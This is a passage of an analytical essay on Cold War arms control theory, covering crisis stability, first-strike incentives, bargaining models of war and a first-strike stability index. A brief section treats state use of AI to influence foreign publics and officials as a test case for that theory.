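# The purposes of arms control, stability and a lower likelihood of war, and how they apply to AI-enabled influence

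## What arms control is and the purposes its theorists gave it

Arms control is mutual restraint by possible enemies on weapons or their use. They may sign a treaty, or each may hold back for as long as the other does. Disarmament, by contrast, is the reduction or abolition of weapons as a goal in itself. Scholars and government advisers, most of them American or British, worked out the theory between about 1958 and 1962, with the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry in mind. These theorists gave arms control three purposes: to make war less likely, to limit the damage if war comes, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it.

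### From disarmament to cooperation between enemies

For more than a decade after 1945, when governments discussed controlling weapons, they mostly discussed getting rid of them. The United States made a series of proposals, including the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy and the Open Skies plan for aerial inspection. None succeeded, mainly because the Soviet Union objected to the verification that Western governments thought essential, as Larsen writes in *An Introduction to Arms Control* (2002). Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement.

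In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), the political scientist Robert Jervis recalls that people in the 1950s saw military policy and disarmament as unconnected, if not opposed. Memories of McCarthyism were fresh, and an American who spoke of common interests with Moscow risked sounding soft on communism.

The fear of surprise attack, the subject of an international conference in Geneva in 1958, changed the argument. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted in 2005), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that preventing such an attack was not a matter of disarmament, though diplomats still treated it as one. A government that wants to rule out surprise attack needs nuclear forces that would survive one. It also has reason to want the same for its enemy, since an enemy with vulnerable missiles may feel it has to fire them early. So both sides keep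 their forces and cooperate to make them harder to destroy, less prone to accident and less dependent on being used quickly.

Schelling drew conclusions from this that sounded perverse to people used to thinking in terms of disarmament. Enemies might sensibly negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different ones. If missile submarines were hard to find and under no pressure to fire quickly, both sides might do well to build more of them. He imagined a sharp rise in the American defence budget to pay for better-protected missiles and more reliable communications, with the aim of producing a force that reacts slowly. He also saw that a weapon's cruelty could count in its favour, because a missile that can destroy a city but cannot hit another missile gives its owner no reason to shoot first. Two such forces facing each other resemble an exchange of hostages.

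Larsen reports that many disarmers regarded this as treason to their cause. They also argued, with some force, that people who keep weapons end up using them. Schelling answered that total disarmament would not prevent a new arms race, and that in a nearly weaponless world a small amount of cheating would give a large advantage. He conceded that stable deterrence was "a poor second best" to a peaceful world without arms. His reply shows that disarmament has its own dangers, but not that two armed enemies can deter each other indefinitely. That was worrying because so many people could die if deterrence failed. The mathematician Donald Brennan was guest editor of *Arms Control* (1960), the issue of Daedalus in which Schelling's essay first appeared. He cited a study prepared for hearings in 1959, which estimated that an attack on the United States with 263 bombs would kill 50 million people.

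### Deterrence, first strikes and the security dilemma

Arms control theory rests partly on deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. One of Brennan's examples is a policeman whose presence on the beat deters some criminals. The threat has to be believable. The person threatened also has to believe that he will be safe if he behaves well, because if he expects punishment either way, he may as well act.

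A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's ability to hit back. Brennan had in mind a nuclear Pearl Harbor, a sudden raid on bombers and missiles that leaves the victim too little to retaliate with. A second-strike force can survive such an attack and retaliate. The standard example in 1960 was the new Polaris submarine, hidden at sea. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability means that neither has a strong incentive to answer the other's forces with more or newer weapons. "Strategic stability" usually means both together, though some authors use it for anything that helps to avoid war.

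Offence and defence can be hard to tell apart. A reconnaissance satellite, for example, can find targets for an attacker or warn a defender that an attack is coming. Schelling thought that one's view of satellites should depend on which use would matter more, and that the answer might change within a year. Much of arms control theory consists of similar arguments about particular machines, and he admitted that experts would disagree about them and that the public would struggle to follow.

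A security dilemma arises when one state's measures for its own safety make another less safe. Even bomb shelters, which look harmless, can have this effect. A government that can shelter its people has less to fear from retaliation, so its rival may wonder what it is planning. Schelling suspected that the American government disliked civil defence partly because it feared starting a "civil-defense race" with the Soviet Union. Larsen writes that states without mutual trust read each other's programmes in the worst light and respond in kind, which can lead to an arms race, sharper crises and possibly war.

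### The three purposes and their variants

The standard statement of arms control's purposes is in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), a short book by Schelling and Morton Halperin. It grew out of a summer study at Harvard and MIT, and members of the incoming Kennedy administration had copies within weeks of the inauguration, according to Gavin's reappraisal of Schelling, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026). Schelling and Halperin wrote that possible enemies share an interest in avoiding "a war that neither side wants", in keeping down the expense and danger of competing in arms, and in limiting how far a war spreads and how destructive it becomes if one breaks out.

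The first clause applies only to wars that neither side wants. The clause about cost includes the dangers of an arms race as well as the money spent on it.

Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations writing in the same years, defined arms control as restraint that states exercise internationally over the number, character, development and use of weapons. He defined disarmament as the reduction or abolition of armaments. The two overlap. The global conventions against chemical and biological weapons are disarmament by any standard, but according to Larsen, the United States joined them because it judged that keeping such weapons would add nothing to its security. Bull's list of purposes also included a moral one, which the Americans left out.

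The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn gave another list of arms control objectives in 1967. Michael Krepon presents it alongside the earlier one in *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2018).

| Purpose | Schelling and Halperin | Bull | Kahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make war less likely | Avoid a war that neither side wants | Contribute to security and stop the drift to war | Make the situation more stable; reduce the occasions and causes of war |
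| Limit the damage | Curtail the scope and violence of a war | Not on his list | Make wars less destructive |
| Reduce the cost | Minimise the costs and risks of arms competition | Free resources that would go to armaments | Save money, as a lower priority |
| Moral purpose | None | Stop preparation for war because it is wrong | None |

Kahn separates stability from the number of occasions for dispute, while Schelling and Halperin do not. A situation can be stable, in the sense that neither side's forces give it an incentive to attack, and still produce many occasions for dispute. The distinction matters for anything that changes what people believe without changing either side's forces.

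Most analysts have ranked preventing war first among the three purposes. Bernard Brodie was an exception, with more sympathy for saving money than for preventing war or limiting damage. Larsen writes that in practice the aim of preventing a surprise nuclear attack came to overshadow everything else, and that success there would indirectly serve the other purposes. That seems too optimistic, because a government that pursues all three will sometimes have to choose between them. Schelling's slow-reacting missile force would make war less likely but cost more. Larsen lists missile defences among the ways to limit damage, while Schelling and his colleagues came to hold that such defences undermine mutual deterrence.

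### Two postulates

Jervis found that all this writing rested on two assumptions. One, which he called the fundamental postulate of arms control, was that hostile states almost always have important military interests in common, even though this is the field where they seem most opposed. They share these interests because both can lose a war, in the sense that each would have preferred some other outcome to fighting. Schelling's examples were a shared interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, avoiding false alarms, not letting a third country drag them into war, and not paying for measures that cancel each other out. Acting on these interests did not require trust. Schelling noted that ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass.

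The other postulate is that arms control is part of security policy, not an alternative to it. Schelling and Halperin said that almost every aim of arms control was also an aim of national military strategy. This view depends on first accepting, as Brodie had argued at the start of the nuclear age, that the main purpose of armed forces is to prevent war rather than to win it. Helping an enemy protect his missiles can make sense for that purpose, though it would be absurd if the aim were to win.

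Jervis thought the claim about common interests was the stronger of the two, because it holds even against an aggressive opponent. In the Second World War, for example, both sides refrained from using poison gas. The claim that good arms control is good military policy holds up less well. A government facing an expansionist opponent may want that opponent's forces to be vulnerable, because its own threats are more credible when carrying them out would not be suicidal. Both camps can cite a war as evidence, since the First World War is often attributed to threats and insecurity, and British conciliation of Germany ended in the Second.

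In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Schelling himself sent President Kennedy a memorandum on how to use nuclear weapons to bargain. Gavin reads it as saying that the United States should be ready to explode one on Soviet territory to demonstrate resolve. Gavin sees little in the proposal that was stabilising, and it is hard to disagree. The postulate holds when governments want safety from war, but they also want to get their way by raising the risk of war, and there it fails.

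### Treaties and tacit restraint

In this theory, arms control does not require a signed agreement. Schelling's main example was the pause in nuclear testing then under way. American and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating a test ban without success, yet for some time neither country had tested. Without a treaty or a right of inspection, neither could be sure that the other was not secretly setting off small explosions. The pause lasted because each side expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. Schelling called this genuine arms control, since a signed treaty depends on the same expectation.

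He found more cases. Patrolling bombers stayed behind certain lines, neither side jammed the other's military communications, and both "very obviously abstain from assassination". Brennan added the unarmed border between the United States and Canada, but admitted that many students of the subject would keep the term for explicit agreements.

Unwritten restraint works only if the limit is obvious. Two governments that never discuss the matter can settle on "no tests" or "no nuclear weapons", but they are very unlikely to settle on a particular explosive yield or altitude. If each picks its own exceptions, the other will soon suspect a breach. A treaty can make fine distinctions because its text records them. In a tacit arrangement, as Schelling put it, "the spirit bears most of the burden", and each side has to show by its conduct what it is doing and what it expects in return.

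The weakness is that either party can withdraw without warning. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, about a year after the essay came out.

### Where the treaties stand

The best-known agreements to come out of the theory date from 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Gavin writes that both were arguably based on the idea that mutual vulnerability creates stability. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of missiles, ended in 2019.

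That left New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia. It expired in February 2026. President Trump had not tried to negotiate a successor and turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits, according to Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In a podcast that week, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. If the report was right, this was a poor form of tacit restraint, because two suspicious parties will interpret "nothing drastic" differently, and the deal lacked the treaty's numerical limits.

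The six months ended in August. In September, Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that Washington had still failed to engage constructively with Russia or China, despite promising a "new era" of arms control that would include both.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen, the first summit of its kind. They repeated the formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal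 is much smaller. Xi did not repeat the usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, but it is unclear whether the omission was significant. According to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the day after the summit that there were no grounds to speak of a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or among the three countries, though the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer.

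Jervis noted that states may "realize" a common interest in the sense of understanding it, but not in the sense of putting it into practice. The three presidents at Shenzhen were in roughly that position. Krepon had noticed the pattern earlier, writing on Arms Control Wonk that arms control is in theory most useful when war is most likely, but that governments see less use in it as relations worsen.

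### AI-enabled influence as a test

AI-enabled influence is a state's use of AI to change what foreign publics, officials or commanders believe and do. Examples include a forged recording of a general, a network of automated accounts that argue with voters in another country, and a stream of messages written to influence one particular minister. Arms control theory was built around missiles and is hard to apply to this kind of influence. AI-enabled influence destroys nothing, so there is no first strike in the literal sense and no warhead to count. It goes on in peacetime, while two of the three purposes of arms control concern the outbreak of war and its conduct. Its tools are also civilian, since the model that writes a forged message also writes advertisements and school essays.

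Some of these difficulties affect AI in general. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies lead that of AI, and that AI can change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Verification is an even greater problem. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons it gave off, but nobody has a comparable measurement for what an AI system will do. Fujimoto and Benz write about military systems, which at least belong to armed forces, whereas anyone can buy much of what a state would need for influence.

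Arms control theory leaves room for AI-enabled influence. Schelling's 1960 essay named military technology as a main determinant of the likelihood of war. When he and Halperin restated the premise in their book a year later, in the passage that Gavin quotes, they added "present military expectations", and influence works on expectations.

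## Crisis stability and the incentive to strike first

Two governments that both prefer peace can still go to war if each fears that the other is about to attack and expects to fare worse if it is hit first. Attacking for this reason is called pre-emption. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, which removes this reason to attack. It was the early arms control theorists' main idea for making war less likely, and in 1991 Jervis found that arms control theory, and to a lesser extent its practice, still centred on it.

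### How it differs from deterrence and other kinds of stability

Deterrence works on a government that expects to be worse off after attacking than it is at peace. American planners in the Cold War tested it in roughly this way. They estimated the harm the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked and compared it with the harm it would suffer if it did nothing, which they put at zero. Glenn Kent, an air force general who later worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, was never happy with this test because doing nothing may also be dangerous in a crisis. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) described the expected harm from waiting as the harm from being struck multiplied by the chance of being struck.

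So a government can be thoroughly deterred, much preferring peace to even a successful attack, and still attack because it no longer believes it can have peace. The planners also tested only one side, leaving out the possibility that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike.

Arms-race stability concerns a slower process. A decision to pre-empt takes minutes or days, while a decision to build more missiles takes years to have any effect. One kind of stability can exist without the other. If both sides keep adding submarines that nobody can find, they are in an arms race, but neither has more reason than before to strike first.

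"Strategic stability" is the loosest of these terms. Some people use it to mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), found that the United States used the phrase most consistently, often in the narrow sense of crisis and arms-race stability. But the US government's 2010 review of nuclear policy used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times in its main text without defining them.

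Crisis stability, strictly defined, is about the incentive to strike first, but crises can also get out of hand when neither side gains by striking first. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) therefore treats the incentive to use nuclear weapons first and the controllability of escalation as separate variables. In the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow briefly lost control of escalation when a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 aircraft against its wishes.

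### The burglar downstairs

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of Schelling's best-known book, gives the standard account of the incentive to strike first. It opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. He may also think that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. It seems that a temptation on each side, too small to cause an attack by itself, could grow with every round of suspicion until somebody fires.

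Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), asked whether two rational people could fall into this trap. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being the victim of a surprise attack −0.5. Neither side wants a war, since even a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace.

He then supposed that each side has some known chance of attacking when it should not, whether from irrationality, an accident, or a mistake about what that side really wants. With the chance at 0.2 for both, waiting is worth 0.64 to each and attacking 0.40, so both wait. With the chance at 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.10, so both attack, as they do whenever the chance is above 0.5.

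Schelling was surprised to find no "multiplier", his term for the growth of fear by mutual suspicion. If each side's chance of attacking irrationally is below 0.5, each can see that the other has no sufficient reason to attack in self-defence, so it has only the original 0.2 chance to worry about. If either side's chance is above 0.5, both attack for certain. For example, if the burglar has a 0.8 chance of shooting irrationally and the householder only 0.2, the householder shoots in self-defence, and the burglar, who knows this, tries to shoot first. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the players move in turn.

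If a householder's finger tightens on the trigger as he grows more frightened, and an armed burglar sees this and grows more frightened too, each man's chance of shooting depends on the other's. Suppose, for illustration, that each man's chance of shooting is 2 per cent plus half of the other's. Both chances then settle at 4 per cent. If each man adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 20 per cent. If each adds all of it, the chances keep rising until somebody shoots.

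Schelling found ways that even a government that calculates could behave like the nervous householder. Its members may have different thresholds for attacking, so more of them vote to attack as an enemy attack seems more likely, and one or two absences can decide the vote. Or the government may respond to rising danger by accepting weaker evidence from its warning system, which makes a false alarm more likely to start a war.

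Schelling's analysis is thus less alarming than his opening story. Two calm governments that understand each other's position don't go to war out of mutual fear alone. There must first be some outside source of danger, and it must be either large or amplified by nerves, politics or machinery.

### The threshold for striking

A short formula gives how large the danger of attack must be for a state to have an incentive to strike first. Let P be the value the state puts on peace, F the value it puts on striking first, and S the value it puts on being struck. Let w be the state's estimate of the chance that the other side will attack if the state waits.

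If the state strikes, it gets F. If it waits, it gets S with probability w and P with probability 1 − w. Striking is therefore the better choice when

F > (1 − w)P + wS

which rearranges to

w > (P − F)/(P − S).

The numerator is what the state loses by attacking an enemy that would have left it alone. The denominator is what the state loses if it is struck instead of remaining at peace. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and only their proportions matter.

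| Case | P | F | S | Strike when w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking first helps a good deal | 0 | −60 | −100 | 0.60 |
| Striking first helps little | 0 | −90 | −100 | 0.90 |
| Peace itself looks bad | −40 | −60 | −100 | 0.33 |

In the first case war is a disaster whoever starts it, but a state suffers 60 if it strikes first and 100 if it is attacked. It therefore strikes once it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If the other side protects its forces better, so that striking first means suffering 90, the state has to be at least 90 per cent sure of an attack before it strikes. Most of the measures the arms controllers proposed were meant to move governments from the first case to the second.

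The formula assumes that the attacker gets the full benefit of going first even if the enemy was about to launch. Schelling's more general rule drops this assumption. Suppose that attacking an enemy who is also attacking catches few of his missiles on the ground and leaves the attacker at −90, while attacking an unready enemy still gives −60. The threshold then rises from 0.60 to about 0.86, because striking first prevents less damage when the enemy is already attacking.

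The third row has the same weapons as the first, but the government dislikes its prospects in peacetime, and the threshold falls by nearly half. Jervis pointed out that the standard treatment of crisis stability compares striking first with striking second and leaves out how a state values continued peace. A state that is content and expects to do well may hold back from attacking even when striking first has a large advantage, while one that expects its position to decline can rationally attack for a small advantage.

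If P fell below −60, the state would attack even if it were certain that the other side would not. Deterrence would have failed, and the state would start a preventive war, one fought now because it expects the balance to worsen later. Jervis complained that arms control theorists had paid too little attention to this. The omission is serious because improving the enemy's silos makes attacking less attractive but doesn't make a government any happier with its future.

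Because w is a person's estimate rather than a property of weapons, it can rise even when no missile has moved. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) examines how leaders might convince themselves that war was inevitable and that striking second would do them too much harm.

### When no bargain will hold

The political scientist James Fearon treated the problem as one of bargaining in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is destructive, there should normally be some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that no such division may exist under some conditions, including when there is an advantage in striking first.

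Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, which they can divide as they like. If they fight, whichever strikes first has a 0.7 chance of winning all of it, and the other has a 0.3 chance. Each also loses 0.15 by fighting, whoever wins. A state that strikes first can therefore expect 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, so neither state will be content with a smaller share. Together they want 1.10, which is more than the 1 available, so no division can satisfy both.

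In general, no peaceful settlement exists when striking first raises a side's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the gain is 0.4 and the combined costs are 0.3. If war cost each side 0.25, each would settle for a share of 0.45, leaving 0.10 to divide between them.

Both sides in this example are rational and correctly informed. Each would be better off with an equal share than in a war that either might start, but neither can trust the other's promise to keep to equal shares, because whoever breaks it first gets 0.55 instead of 0.50. This situation is harsher than Schelling's, in which the players preferred peace to a successful surprise attack and would attack only if some outside danger prompted them to.

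Fearon's condition also applies less well to nuclear war. Striking first can never raise the chance of victory by more than 1, so the condition cannot hold once the two sides' combined losses exceed the value of what is in dispute. In a large nuclear exchange they almost certainly would. The condition fits better where a surprise attack might win a war with few losses, for instance by destroying an air force on its runways. Historical evidence is needed to establish how often states have actually gone to war in order to pre-empt an attack.

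### Powell's doubts

*Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) models nuclear crises as games and describes a completely stable class of them, in which the probability of a nuclear exchange is zero even though striking first has an advantage. Powell identified four general conditions that together guarantee this stability. The usual argument is that a government that thinks war likely enough may see a first strike as the least of evils, even when retaliation is certain to be terrible. Powell concluded that this reasoning focuses too narrowly on first-strike advantages, which are only one of several interacting factors.

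The threshold formula treats w as given, but in a game between two governments w depends on whether the other side has a reason to attack. If its only reason is fear of being attacked, somebody must first have given grounds for fear. The formula also allows a government only to strike or to wait, whereas in a crisis it can usually back down. Suppose backing down means a loss of 30 and a successful first strike means a loss of 60. A frightened government will then back down if doing so ends the danger, and an opponent who understands this need not fear a desperate attack.

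On this reasoning, a crisis becomes dangerous when one of the assumptions fails. A government may doubt that surrender would stop the missiles, wrongly believe that its opponent prefers war, or lose control of its own forces. All three are plausible, and Powell's result does not rule them out in a real crisis, since it applies only where his conditions hold. He did establish that a first-strike advantage does not by itself make a crisis dangerous. Schelling's own calculations pointed the same way, although later writers remembered his burglar example better than those calculations.

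Stability is harder to guarantee when there are more nuclear powers. In a version of the model with M powers, a crisis is completely stable if the threshold for striking is above (M − 1)/M. For three powers that is two-thirds, so the 0.6 in the first example would be too low. Canavan's game-theoretic study at the Los Alamos laboratory, *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, likewise found that three-way rivalries create incentives to strike and to pre-empt, and that these incentives grow as forces shrink. Joint reductions by China, Russia and the United States could therefore make a crisis among them less stable.

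### Silos, submarines and warheads

The values of F and S depend heavily on which weapons each side owns and where it keeps them. A missile in a silo, an underground concrete tube, stays in one place, and the enemy knows where. An enemy with accurate missiles may hope to destroy it before it is launched, so its owner has a reason to launch it early. Neither side has that reason to strike early when the missile is on a submarine on patrol, because the enemy can't find the submarine and its crew can wait. An attacker might be in the first row of the table if the enemy keeps its missiles in silos, and in the second if it keeps them on submarines.

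Schelling described a range of weapons, from those useful only for striking back to those useful only for striking first. A pure strike-back weapon would be too well hidden to destroy and too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. A pure first-strike weapon would either not survive an enemy attack or be good only for finding the enemy's missiles before launch. Most weapons fall in between, and he warned against trying to abolish everything that might be useful in a first strike, since too little might be left to retaliate with. He also thought the American navy had to search hard for ways to detect submarines, in case the Russians found one first, while hoping that no such method existed.

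A submarine's vulnerability to a first strike depends on where it is. In Kent's list of what an attacker would want to hit, submarines in port came first, ahead of bombers on the ground and missiles in silos, and submarines on patrol came last. A treaty that cuts the number of submarines without raising the share at sea can therefore make a first strike more tempting.

The number of warheads on each missile matters as much. An attacker who wants to be reasonably sure of destroying a silo might aim two warheads at it, so threatening 100 silos would take 200 warheads. That requires 200 missiles if each carries one warhead, but only 20 if each carries ten.

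Suppose that each side has 100 missiles in silos and that two warheads always destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 of the enemy's missiles and has none left, while the enemy still has 50. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can fire 20 missiles, destroy all 100 of the enemy's, and keep 80 missiles with 800 warheads. The extra warheads give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, even though neither side has added any missiles.

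Real attacks would go less smoothly. Jervis thought that the vulnerability of command centres gave the attacker an even greater advantage than multiple warheads did. He added that these advantages matter only to a government preoccupied with how many warheads each side would have left. Leaders who think a war would devastate both countries regardless would not be much tempted by a better ratio of surviving warheads, but many planners did count warheads.

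The United States built such a missile anyway. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft recommended putting 100 of the new M-X missiles, with ten warheads each, into silos, and the air force eventually deployed 50. An attacker might then have been able to destroy 500 warheads with 100 of its own. Kent, who helped to defend the commission's report before the Senate, admits in his memoir that the deployment reduced first-strike stability, though he admired the report for finding a politically acceptable rationale. The American government's 2010 policy review instead justified cutting its land-based missiles to one warhead each as a way to reduce the incentive to strike first.

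Larger missile forces can reduce the incentive to strike first. Schelling considered a case in which a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles.

| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Attacking missiles needed | Ratio of attacker to defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over a half | Just over 200 | 1 to 1 |
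| 400 | Just over three-quarters | Over 800 | 2 to 1 |
| 800 | Just over seven-eighths | Over 2,400 | 3 to 1 |

With more missiles on both sides, an attacker needs a larger lead, cheating on a useful scale becomes harder, and neither government needs to panic if it falls slightly behind. Schelling rightly called this too simple to be a strong case for arms races. He made the calculation before missiles carried several independently aimed warheads. With ten warheads on each missile, about 240 missiles would be enough to attack the other side's 800, so large numbers would no longer give the protection he found.

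A government can also make its forces safer by visibly limiting its own capacity for surprise attack. Schelling illustrated the logic with two business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

Suppose victory is worth 1.25 to each side and peace is worth 1. Both sides will then attack. But if an attack has only a 60 per cent chance of achieving surprise, and is worth nothing when it fails, the expected value of attacking falls to 0.75. Both sides can now wait, as long as neither thinks the chance of an irrational attack by the other is above 25 per cent. A state in this position benefits from being less capable of surprise attack, and benefits more if its enemy can see this.

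### An index of first-strike stability

Kent and his RAND colleague David Thaler turned these comparisons into a single number in *First-Strike Stability* (1989). They separated first-strike stability, which depends only on the make-up and readiness of the two sides' nuclear forces, from crisis stability, which also depends on stress, ambiguous information and misjudged intentions. Kent thought nobody could quantify crisis stability.

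The method begins with a hypothetical first strike. The attacker hits targets in order of reward, using up its own weapons and destroying the victim's, until further attacks would hardly reduce the retaliation. Both sides then use their remaining weapons against what the other values: its population, war industries, leadership and some of its other forces. A curve converts the number of weapons into a percentage of damage. Kent and Thaler estimated that 2,000 weapons would destroy 80 per cent of what the United States valued but about 55 per cent of what the Soviet Union valued, because the American targets were more concentrated.

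Each side's cost is then

cost = damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted).

The last term reflects an assumption that governments would count the enemy's survival as a loss, but a smaller one than their own destruction. If both countries lose 70 per cent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The index divides each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, then multiplies the two results. A value of 1 means that neither side gains by striking first. The index falls to 0 if either side's cost of striking first is 0.

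Suppose a side suffers 60 per cent damage and inflicts 80 per cent if it goes first, with the figures reversed if it goes second. Its cost is 0.66 if it goes first and 0.92 if it goes second, a ratio of about 0.72. If the other side's position is the same, the index is about 0.51. If both sides then send more of their submarines to sea, so that whoever goes first suffers 78 per cent damage and inflicts 80 per cent, the index rises to about 0.94, although a war would be just as bad for the victim and much worse for the attacker.

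Kent's team used the index to compare forces and did not claim that any particular value was safe. They judged that in the late 1980s each side had enough survivable weapons that neither would gain much from a first strike. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) had already found that reducing the number of weapons does little for stability and can even harm it, because the type of weapon and how it is based matter more. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) extended the method to missile defences, which can undermine stability if they are strong enough.

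The team found that some cheating on arms control agreements would be stabilising, but this seemed so shocking that they decided not to emphasise it. If each side knew that the other had hidden extra missiles but did not know where, neither could target the other's hidden missiles, and a first strike would look less promising.

Another was that putting forces on alert in a crisis could make war less likely, because it sends submarines to sea and mobile missiles out of their garrisons. This holds for the gap between F and S, which is all the index measures, but an alert may also look like preparation for an attack and so raise the other side's w. Schelling saw this problem in 1960 and advised that if the United States kept bombers in the air, it should choose flight patterns that plainly made them safer and did not bring them closer to launching a surprise attack.

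The index has other weaknesses. The figure of 0.3 is a guess about what leaders want. Multiplying the ratios also obscures which side has the incentive, since a value of 0.5 may mean that both sides gain moderately by going first, or that one gains a lot and the other nothing. The index also omits the value of peace, Jervis's missing term. It is still useful for comparing two proposed treaties, because it makes planners ask what would survive. But it would be misleading as a forecast of whether a crisis would lead to war, and Kent never offered it as one.

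### Devices that change their effect

Such calculations go out of date. Schelling warned in 1960 that a device both sides welcome one year may threaten them the next, and he gave examples besides reconnaissance satellites. Two governments might build a network of warning stations to reassure each other, then find that it gives too many false alarms. They might ban very accurate guidance systems because these help an attacker, then learn that mobile missiles, which are hard to destroy, cannot work without them.

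Many experts had expected underground missiles to be simple, sturdy and hard to destroy. Within a few years, by 1960, many feared that greater accuracy and larger warheads had made existing missiles better suited to a first strike than to a second.

Schelling concluded that by the time two governments agree on which missiles to ban or where to put the radars, new evidence may have shown that the reasoning behind the agreement was wrong.

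## Whether more stable forces make war less likely

The case for preventing war through arms control is that some wars start because a government fears the other side is about to strike. The weapons on both sides make this fear stronger or weaker, and governments can change those weapons by agreement. The right kind of agreement therefore makes war less likely.

Jervis wrote that any theory of how arms control makes war less likely must rest on a theory of why wars start, and he thought the usual one left out most of the reasons. Even if every premise is true, the conclusion that arms control makes war less likely also requires that agreements don't make some other kind of war more likely.

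### How often fear of attack starts a war

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for pre-emptive wars among the wars between states since 1816. He classed a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He found three, which an essay for the Carnegie Council lists as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The first is open to dispute, because historians still argue about what drove the governments of 1914. According to the essay, pre-emptive wars are rare because enemies seldom know whether the other side is mobilising to attack or to defend itself, so they are seldom sure enough of an attack to start a war over it.

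*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) got a much higher figure by a different method. Lindley used databases of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, which record who attacked and who wanted to change the status quo. If a state content with the status quo attacked one that was not, he assumed it acted out of fear and classed the war as pre-emptive or preventive. His best estimate was 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. The attackers in these wars had on average less than half the power of the states they attacked, which suggests they acted more out of desperation than to exploit an opportunity.

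The databases don't record how close the feared attack was, so Lindley could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. Preventive wars probably account for much of the gap between his count of 23 and Reiter's count of three. Protecting missiles does little to prevent such wars, because the government that starts one fears long-term decline.

Jervis applied a stricter test by looking for wars in which both sides, just after the fighting began, would have preferred to return to the prewar peace. He found it hard to name even one.

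There are two good replies to these counts. One, made in Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, is that a first-strike advantage leaves less room for a settlement, so it can contribute to wars that nobody would call pre-emptive. In the earlier example, two states dispute something worth 1, and each would lose 0.25 by fighting. If striking first gives a 0.7 chance of winning, each expects 0.45 from attacking first, which leaves only 0.10 to bargain over. Without that advantage, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.25 from a war, which leaves 0.50.

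Now suppose that one state overrates its chance of winning by 0.15. Without the first-strike advantage, the two states still have a range of 0.35 to bargain over. With it, they want 1.05 between them, which is more than there is to divide, so they can't settle. A historian would blame the resulting war on overconfidence, and Reiter would be right not to count it, but the war would not have happened without the first-strike advantage.

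The other reply is that in nearly all the wars in these counts, at least one side had no nuclear weapons. A government might start an ordinary war because it wanted a province and expected to win. That motive is much weaker when any war would be ruinous. Jervis himself found it hard to see how such a war could start unless at least one side thought war inevitable and preferred to strike first. So pre-emption could be a rare cause of war in general and still be a leading cause of nuclear war. There are no cases to check this against, so much of the argument for crisis stability rests on reasoning rather than on the historical record.

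### Weapons and political conflict

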